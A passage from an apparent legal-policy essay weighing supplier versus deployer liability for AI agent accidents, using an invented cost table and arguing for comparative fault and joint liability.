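The usual objection to supplier liability is that deployers will take fewer precautions if somebody else pays for their accidents. An example shows when this could happen. Suppose agent accidents cost each deployer $100 a year. The supplier can prevent $60 of this by spending $10 on a better default, and the deployer can prevent another $30 by spending $10 on backups and access tokens with narrower permissions. Each spends the $10 only if that reduces its own costs.

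| Who bears the loss | Supplier acts? | Deployer acts? | Total cost, including precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone | Yes | No | $50 |
| Deployer alone | No | Yes | $80 |
| Half each | Yes | Yes | $30 |

On these invented figures, the objection is right that full supplier liability gives the deployer no financial reason to take a cheap precaution, but full deployer liability removes the supplier's incentive to take a better one. Both have reason to act if the deployer bears more than a third of the loss and the supplier more than a sixth. Comparative fault can do better than a fixed split because a deployer can reduce its share by taking proper care.

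Deployers also lose things that a court would not fully replace, such as the weekend Crane spent rebuilding bookings and perhaps some of his customers' trust. The absence of supplier liability has not made deployers careful. Thousands of people made OpenClaw reachable from the internet, and Claude Code users started a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode, though few could have expected a supplier to pay for the results. Supplier liability might still make some deployers more careless, but many were acting out of convenience or did not know what a setting did.

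The objection is more serious when the deployer handles other people's data, because the deployer then has less of its own to lose. Comparative fault can already address this by making the deployer pay its share of the loss to injured third parties. If the deployer has no money or insurance, however, the victims would bear the deployer's share in states where each defendant pays only its own. The supplier would pay it under joint liability.
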